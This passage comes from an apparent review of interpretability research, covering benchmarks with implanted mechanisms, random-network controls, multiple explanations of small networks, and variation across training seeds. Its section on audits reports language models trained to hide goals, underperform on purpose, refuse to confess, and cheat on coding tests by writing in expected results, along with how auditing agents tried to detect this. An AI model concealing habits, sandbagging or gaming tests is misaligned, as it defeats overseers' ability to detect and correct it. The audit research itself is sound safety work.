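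Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry at all, or may store the carry in a form that these methods cannot represent. The same method found answer positions in the same models, so its failure to find a carry is some evidence that the models do not store one in a similar form.

Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary neurons for locating quantities that a researcher had specified in advance. For answer positions in easy science questions, the best layer of Gemma-2 scored 80 per cent when researchers selected from neurons and 70 per cent when they selected from the autoencoder's features.

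Later in 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reported progress on both parts of the benchmark. Teams found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable contributions. Methods that could represent quantities non-linearly were substantially better at locating them. Some attempts that failed in early 2025 might therefore have succeeded a few months later. But flexible methods can also produce more false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of matching quantities to activity can generally produce explanations even for random networks.

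### Audits of models with hidden habits

In another kind of test, one team trains a language model to have a hidden goal or habit, and other people try to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that it did so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that audited the model detected its objective. With only four teams, this result is consistent with any true success rate between about 20 and 99 per cent. In a similar exercise, auditors who could observe only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

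People cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 habits, such as inventing citations about AI safety, flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

For half of the versions, they used 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the habit. For the other half, they used 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model showed the habit. They then trained every version not to confess. Some learned only from evasive answers, while others also learned from confessions marked as bad.

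The agent could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than in chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. One made the audited model write what a user might say next, and the other set the first words of its answer. Without the second model to generate varied inputs, these techniques did no better than conversation alone.

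Access to the model's internals helped in some versions but not in others. The five tools that used this access included sparse autoencoders, steering, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe a network's activity in words. In versions trained on documents and on evasive answers, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. In versions trained on conversations and evasive answers, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. In versions that had also learned from bad examples of confessions, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty had the lowest overall success rate, 22.3 per cent, because it made the model admit to faults it did not have.

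Some habits were much easier to find with internal evidence than through conversation alone. One version was sceptical about AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with tools that needed no access to the internals. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this habit, but when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it generated users who said they worked for Anthropic. The agent found the habit this way in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

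The agent also failed when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions in this model, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Another model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of its behaviour described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. The success rate therefore depends on both the tool and its user, and a better investigator might find more with the same evidence.

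These audits measure how often an agent can say what a model habitually does, which is slightly different from sensitivity to a compact explanation. Naming the habit could explain many odd answers at once, but the agent did not have to explain how the weights produce it. The score also ignores wrong guesses, so an agent succeeded even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. Estimating the false-positive rate would require audits of models with no implanted habit, scored by how often the agent reports one. Even then, some of those reports could be correct, because Llama may have odd habits of its own.

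### Explanations found in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, where any feature that looks learned is a false positive. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar average and spread, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of both the trained and random models.

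To score a feature, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "words about the sea". The model then predicts, from the explanation alone, whether marked words in a set of passages activate the feature. The explanation gets a high score if these predictions are accurate.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores to features that have no consistent meaning.

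Heap and colleagues suspect that much of the pattern comes from the text. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may largely preserve this sparsity as it passes activity from layer to layer. An autoencoder can then find a feature for the word "however". It is correct to explain the feature as "the word 'however'", but it would be false to say that the model learned it in training.

Heap and colleagues found that a different measure, the number of different tokens that activate each feature, did separate trained from random models. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract things, while in random models they mostly still respond to only one or a few. The usual scores also separate trained from random models better when the models are small. An earlier study of single-layer transformers found a clear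 difference, so a check on a small model may give false confidence about a large one.

A plausible description of one feature falls well short of explaining a behaviour, because an explanation would also have to predict what happens when researchers change the feature. The results therefore don't give a false-positive rate for a complete search, but they show that a list of well-described features is weak evidence that anyone has found what training taught the model.

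### Testing a finding against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how easily a random network can appear to understand text. The researchers gave 300 film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights and found several patterns of activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activity, and it predicted sentiment better than chance.

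Their proposed remedy is a statistical test. Researchers first score the finding in the trained network, for example by the accuracy of a probe. They then repeat the whole analysis on B copies with random weights and count the number m that score at least as well. The p-value, which bounds the risk of accepting such a finding if the trained network were no different from the random ones, is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

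With 20 random copies, p is 1/21 (0.048) if none of them matches the trained network and 2/21 (0.095) if one does. A single match therefore means the finding is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Tests with real tasks changed several conclusions. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the 20 random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, passed this comparison only in the middle layers. In a third test, the researchers tried to read a place's location from a Pythia model's activity as it processed the place's name. For comparison, they kept the trained word representations and randomised only the later processing. The final layers of the trained model still did better than the random versions, so the trained layers had added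 information about location that was not already readable from the word representations.

The test lowers the false-positive rate, but it can also miss real effects. BERT's advantage on sentiment grew in later layers, and a real difference may have been too small to pass with only 20 copies. With 99 copies, a finding can still pass if four copies match it, so researchers with enough computing power can make the test less brittle.

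The paper itself calls removing such errors a very low bar. A method can pass the test and still identify the wrong mechanism, since several different circuits may account for the same behaviour in one trained network. Random weights are also the wrong control for learned behaviour that has no compact explanation, such as the memorised coin tosses. None of these studies tried its method on a network with such behaviour, so the false-positive rate remains unmeasured for the case that matters most when a search fails.

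### From implanted mechanisms to natural ones

Implanted mechanisms are probably easier to find than natural ones. The networks in *InterpBench* are tiny, and each does one thing. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activity, whereas ordinary training might spread a behaviour's cause widely. In the audits, the agent also had the information that there was something to find and that someone had been able to describe it in a sentence.

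Other features of the tests make them harder. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning about their habits, but most habits that arise naturally come without such resistance. A chatbot that rhymes about drains will usually do so for anyone who mentions drains. Gupta and colleagues treat their benchmark as a minimum standard because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large models. But edge attribution patching may have done badly there only because of the networks' unusual gradients, so a method could fail on them and still work on ordinary models.

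The results so far suggest that methods become less sensitive as tests become more realistic. Gupta and colleagues found signs that circuits in their trained networks are harder to find than the same circuits in Tracr's output. In the audits, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and evasive answers, and in 82.6 per cent on those also trained on bad confessions. Its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of about 31 per cent on models that learned their habit from conversations. Learning from example conversations is arguably closer to how a model would pick up a habit in ordinary training than reading thousands of reports about itself.

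We therefore can't apply a single sensitivity from these studies to an unexplained behaviour. The success rate on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and from bad confessions, was 22.2 per cent averaged over all the tools. If the false-positive rate were 10 per cent, a failed audit would raise the odds that there was nothing to find by a factor of 6.7 at a sensitivity of 86.6 per cent, but by a factor of less than 1.2 at 22.2 per cent.

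These tests also have a bias that more realistic training would not remove, because every mechanism in them is one that somebody could write down beforehand, as a program, a quantity or a one-sentence habit. A network might have a compact explanation that uses concepts nobody has thought of, and no benchmark of this kind includes such a case. To estimate sensitivity more fairly for the rhyming chatbot, researchers could implant similar quirks in copies of the same model by several training methods, mix in copies with no implanted quirk, and have investigators examine them all without knowing which were which. The estimate would probably still be somewhat too high, since researchers would have invented these quirks too.

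## Experiments that find several explanations for one network

In benchmarks with implanted mechanisms, researchers know the correct explanation. For an ordinary network, they can only check whether an explanation passes their tests, and several may pass. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations and say a method has identifiability if, for a fixed behaviour, only one explanation meets its criteria. They point out that researchers usually assume this when they write about "the circuit" for a task.

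### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so a computer could try every candidate circuit. The researchers searched in two ways, which correspond to the field's two main strategies.

The circuit-first search ran each subset of neurons and connections as its own network and kept as circuits those that always gave the right output. It then tried to read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off, with activity above it counting as 1 and below it as 0. A reading passes if the gates, applied to the 1s and 0s of one layer, always give the 1s and 0s of the next.

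The algorithm-first search starts from a logical formula for XOR and looks for neurons that hold the formula's intermediate results. The test for a match replaces a neuron's activity with its activity on another input and makes the corresponding swap in the formula. The match passes if the network and the formula give the same output after every such swap.

In one XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network. Both passed, with 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

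One circuit in another XOR network of the same size has two competing explanations. The circuit has neurons N1 and N2 in the first hidden layer and N3 and N4 in the second. In both explanations, N1 is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and N2 is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The explanations use different cut-offs for N3 and N4.

| Inputs | N3, cut-off 0.151 | N3, cut-off 0.397 | N4, cut-off 0.777 | N4, cut-off 0.987 | Output |
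|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower cut-offs, N3 detects that the inputs are equal, and the output neuron reverses N3 and ignores N4. With the higher cut-offs, N4 detects that the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies N4 and ignores N3. Both explanations describe the same weights and fit every input. This circuit has 24 readings that pass, and the network's 59 circuits have 114,230 passing readings in total.

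The two explanations differ on what would happen if someone changed N3 alone. The output could change if the output neuron reverses N3, but would not if it does not use N3. The circuit-first criteria do not test this because they only compare the neurons' activity on ordinary inputs. If the output depends on both neurons, both explanations are wrong.

The algorithm-first search does test interventions, and far fewer explanations of this network passed. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed, with 12 ways of matching them to neurons. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the search was limited to those 56 formulas. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are also the same explanation in different words. They use the same neurons and only swap the meanings of 0 and 1. In each of them, the researchers could locate "at least one" in either of two neurons.

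Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number grew from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

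Nobody can search a large network in this way, but Méloux and colleagues searched the last few layers of a network that was bigger than their first and tells handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in those layers. Any working circuit for the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

### Mappings that can match any algorithm

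Language models rarely store a quantity such as "carry the 1" in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use a reversible function, called a mapping, to rewrite a layer's activity in new coordinates, and look for the quantity in one or a few of them. They swap the values of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into ordinary activity and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search, the most successful method in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, learns only linear mappings, which are roughly rotations of the activity.

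Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, almost any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, that every layer can be put into a state that leads to any given output, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.

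If every input produces a distinct state in the network, a complex enough mapping can tell all the inputs apart. After a swap, it can in effect identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's output and put the network into a state that produces that output. The mapping then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Experiments with flexible mappings had similar results. Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and tested an algorithm that checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The mappings also worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names that were not in their training data. Testing on new cases can therefore expose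 some false matches.

A method that can match anything never fails, so it cannot help us interpret a failed search. Researchers usually respond by restricting the mappings. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the success of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively appealing as evidence for linear mappings but could not justify it formally. They recommend linear mappings only where there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers must balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted way to do so.

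Linear mappings can also invent a mechanism. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how with a rule that no competent English model should follow: use "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. Suppose a model's activity includes a number g, which is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and a separate number n, which leads to "is" when positive and "are" when negative. A sentence about one man has g = 1 and n = 1. The mapping rewrites these as

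u = g and v = n − g

so u = 1 and v = 0. Now we copy u = −1 from a sentence about a woman. Converting back gives g = −1 and n = v + u = −1, and the verb changes to "are". The swap makes it look as though gender controls the verb, but the mapping itself supplied the connection.

The researchers found such a false feature in a Pythia model with about a billion weights and another in Llama-3.1, where Mueller and colleagues had looked for the carry in two-digit addition with little success. Using a slightly more flexible linear mapping, the researchers found two dimensions of activity that could control the carry. But removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model probably does not use the two dimensions to add, though it might have compensated for their loss.

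Plotting the model's behaviour helped to identify false features. For a genuine feature, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the false ones, the two groups of inputs differed along one direction, while the output changed along another. Such a plot can be used to rule out an explanation that has passed a swap test.

### Variants of one task in language models

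Two studies seem to disagree about what it means when researchers find different circuits for one task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) conclude that a model can use several mechanisms for one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) conclude that many circuits can carry out the same computation.

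Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. In one task, for example, the model reads which object is in each box and then has to say what box D contains. The variants changed details such as the number of people in a sentence, its grammar or the position of the requested object. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it also worked on related ones.

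| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the right person's name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling what is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen2.5, a circuit found on prompts about the first object scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other.

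A circuit can also combine two mechanisms without losing accuracy, so a high score does not show that a circuit is one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box problems in Llama-3.1. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition.

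Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in a task where the model had to continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands, added a mixed control, and searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits.

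But connections that appeared in only one band's circuit usually helped on the other bands too. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common words also worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the model has redundant routes and that small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

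To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. By removing components, they found that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. For word frequency, the tests could have missed very small effects, or differences inside a component.

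The two studies largely agree where they overlap. Both judge mechanisms mainly by whether a circuit transfers. On the repeated-sequence task, which closely resembles the copying task, Rai and colleagues found that every pair transferred in both directions. Their other variants changed what the model had to track, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only word frequency. A model may well use one mechanism for both rare and common words but different mechanisms for the first and eighth objects in a list.

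The studies do conflict over how much weight to give a circuit's structure as evidence. Rai and colleagues cite low overlap between circuits as evidence of different mechanisms, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found low overlap without any difference in function. Even in Rai and colleagues' results, the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) and in only one (0.55), so overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Their failed transfers are better evidence, but they estimated chance variation by resampling the test prompts, which does not show how much a circuit would change if they had found it from different prompts.

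### Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders are themselves trained networks, each starting from a random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn partly different features. Because the model under study is the same throughout, these differences come from the autoencoders and do not show that the model could have turned out differently.

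Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that one true set of features could lie behind such different dictionaries. Suppose every pattern of activity is a sum of a few basic features, and these occur in enough different combinations. Then any dictionary smaller than the set of basic features that describes the activity exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs, and no other dictionary of the same size as that set can describe it with as few features.

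They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word at first, but to describe a tree in a field, the person needs a second word, "nosidewalk", and has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the two appear separately.

Real autoencoders are usually too small to include every feature. According to the theory, they should still recover the most common ones and merge or omit others. Peng and colleagues tested this by varying the size and training data of autoencoders for two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different data shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. These figures do not measure the effect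 of the seed.

In one small dictionary, a single feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while a larger dictionary separated the three meanings. A feature for words beginning with "a" appeared in the smallest dictionary, was split into narrower features in a medium-sized one and reappeared in the largest. Someone who compared only the small and medium dictionaries might have concluded that the model had no general feature for "a".

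The match rates are consistent with a single underlying set of features, but they do not prove that one exists, because the theorem assumes that activity is a sum of a few features. Many features also had no match. A failed search is worth repeating with other seeds and dictionary sizes. If the chatbot's rhymes depend on a feature that one dictionary missed, another may include it, though repeating the search helps only if the mechanism consists of such features.

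### Weak criteria, redundancy and choice of description

None of these experiments shows that a network's mechanism is indeterminate. The weights determine the result of every intervention, including untried ones. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong, and criteria that accept both are too weak. This applies to the rival accounts of N3 and N4, and is also why removing the supposed carry feature was a useful test.

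Some of these explanations don't conflict. The two XOR formulas with swapped labels describe the same mechanism. When a model has redundant routes, two circuits may each correctly identify one of them, and the full explanation includes both.

When explanations are only approximate, researchers have to choose between them. Suppose two circuits each reproduce 95 per cent of a model's answers, but one fails on long sentences and the other on rare names. The weights determine where each circuit fails, but not which failures matter more. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that either explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model. They compare the situation to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results, and they leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable.

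Most of the experiments here therefore probably find several explanations because their criteria are too weak, and redundancy and rewording probably account for part of the rest. The 45,543 explanations of the XOR network all concern a single training run, so they cannot show whether the network's behaviour is contingent.

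## Experiments that train the same model many times

Researchers have to run a training recipe more than once to learn how often it produces a behaviour. Evolutionary biologists have long asked what would happen if the history of life were rerun, and some of their distinctions apply directly to neural networks.

### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about half a billion years old, and letting it play again. He thought that each replay would produce different animals, and almost certainly no humans. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, disagreed. He pointed out that distant lineages often evolve similar features independently, such as the lensed eyes of vertebrates and octopuses.

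The philosopher John Beatty pointed out in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould used "contingent" in two senses. An outcome can be contingent because it is unpredictable, meaning the same starting point may lead to different results, or because it depends on particular earlier events and would have been different without them. A training run with a fixed seed and a fixed order of floating-point addition is contingent only in the second sense, because every repetition ends with the same weights. A chatbot's habit of quoting proverbs, for example, may still depend on a book of proverbs having come late in training. Researchers can measure unpredictability by counting outcomes over many seeds, but to establish dependence they have to change one event and repeat the training that follows.

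Yemima Ben-Menahem explained in *Historical Contingency* (1997) how an outcome can be contingent even if the laws of nature determine everything. She called an outcome necessary to the extent that it is insensitive to initial conditions, and contingent to the extent that small changes in those conditions would have changed it. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but a marble released on a narrow ridge may end up on either side. Each seed gives a training run different initial conditions, so the probability p that a run shows the behaviour is one measure of how insensitive the behaviour is to them.

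In 1988 Richard Lenski began a laboratory version of Gould's thought experiment, starting 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. His group froze samples every 500 generations. The bacteria lived on glucose, but their liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to use the citrate. For *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen samples of that population and let them evolve again. The ability never appeared among trillions of cells from the ancestor or from the first 15,000 generations, but it appeared significantly more often in later samples. The researchers concluded that some earlier mutation had made the ability easier to acquire, which is contingency in Beatty's sense of dependence.

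In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization* (2016), Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich selected bacteria directly for growth on citrate and obtained the ability dozens of times, within about 100 generations. The ability to use citrate, a rare accident under Lenski's procedure, was therefore close to routine under theirs.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

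On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies gave the same label to an average of 93.1 per cent of the examples. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it takes the shortcut of answering "implied" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Someone who had trained only one copy could not have told whether its score was due to the training procedure or chance.

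The good and bad copies also seem to differ in kind. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who treated a network's error as the height of a landscape in which each point is a possible set of weights. Copies that used grammar lay in one basin and copies that used the shortcut lay in another, so a path between the two groups passes through weights with higher error. Both kinds of copy did about equally well on the training examples, so training did not favour either basin.

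A small test can also create apparent differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a sentence-pair task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated figure for an unlimited supply of test examples was only 0.21, so about 93 per cent of the variance came from which examples were in the test. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation was real. McCoy and colleagues' range of 0 to 66.2 per cent is far too wide to be explained this way, but a researcher who tries ten prompts on each of five chatbots could easily see differences where none exist.

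### Repeating the whole of pretraining

McCoy and colleagues repeated only the last, short stage of training. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, they added nine runs to the existing one. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training program shuffled and packed the text.

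Average accuracy was very similar across seeds, but the models often reached it by getting different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each model with those of the first run using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a question has four options and each model picks them equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, possibly because all the models were still giving the same wrong default answer.

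Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights failed: their training error jumped suddenly, and they ended with unusually low accuracy. Statistics computed from their weights had departed from the pattern of the other eight long before the scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues could recognise both failures from the finished runs, using patterns learned from smaller models, but a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which was too late to be useful.

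Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the runs at each size gave to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. During the first 16 steps, all the models treated every token as about equally likely. They then became much more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart again, because each began to use the context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly grew more similar, but the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had begun.

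Each model's predictions improved throughout, even while the models were becoming less alike. By the end, different runs agreed closely on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare words than they had before training. An odd habit such as rhyming about drains appears only in rare contexts, so close agreement on ordinary text is poor evidence that every run would have the habit.

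### Abilities that some runs acquire and others do not

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these jumps come from looking at only one training run per model size. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

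As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Training only one network at each size could still have shown a sudden jump, because one run might fall in the lower cluster and the next in the upper one. Other seeds at the same sizes gave a smooth improvement. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so they were not an effect of counting each answer as simply right or wrong. When the researchers varied only the number of layers, they also found a genuine threshold, as no network with fewer than three layers succeeded with any seed.

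Training large language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers started from a finished model, the version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the models split into a group near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 learned the format. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned it in all 80 runs when questions made up only 10 per cent of the text.

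The probability p of learning the format therefore rises from near 0 to near 1 as the recipe changes, and the ability is contingent only when p is between these extremes. Full retraining might move these thresholds or change how much the results vary between runs, because all 80 models got most of their weights from a single pretraining run.

### Several mechanisms for modular addition

A behaviour that appears in every run may still have a different mechanism in each. The best-understood example is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock face that number is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

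Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this with 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the positions of a and b using the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

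and the matching formula for the sine, which together give the angle of the sum. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is right.

With the frequency k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could change which scores highest. If the network adds the scores for k = 1 and k = 41, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.84. Real networks use several frequencies for this reason, and different seeds lead to different sets.

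In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues named this algorithm the clock and found a different one, the pizza, in similar networks. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and 2 and 8 lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore get the sum from the line the midpoint falls on, without multiplying sines and cosines.

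The pizza method works poorly for numbers that are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint lies close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The network therefore needs another frequency at which the same two numbers are closer together. Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart because the distance between the numbers affects a pizza network's confidence but not a clock network's. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran several copies of both in parallel.

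Results like these bear on the universality hypothesis, the idea that different models trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026). In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda distinguished a strong version, in which the same features and circuits recur across models, from a weak version, in which only the general principles do.

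Chughtai and colleagues tested the weak and strong versions of universality on groups, which are sets of operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. The clock algorithm is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. They concluded that all their networks used algorithms from this family, but that the choice of representations and the order in which the networks learned them varied from run to run. They took this as support for weak universality and evidence against the strong version.

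Dashiell Stander, Qinan Yu and colleagues examined similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and described a different algorithm, which uses smaller groups inside the larger one to sort the operations into blocks. If they are right, the earlier comparison attributed to the networks a common mechanism that they did not have. Comparing mechanisms across seeds therefore depends on correctly identifying the mechanism within each network.

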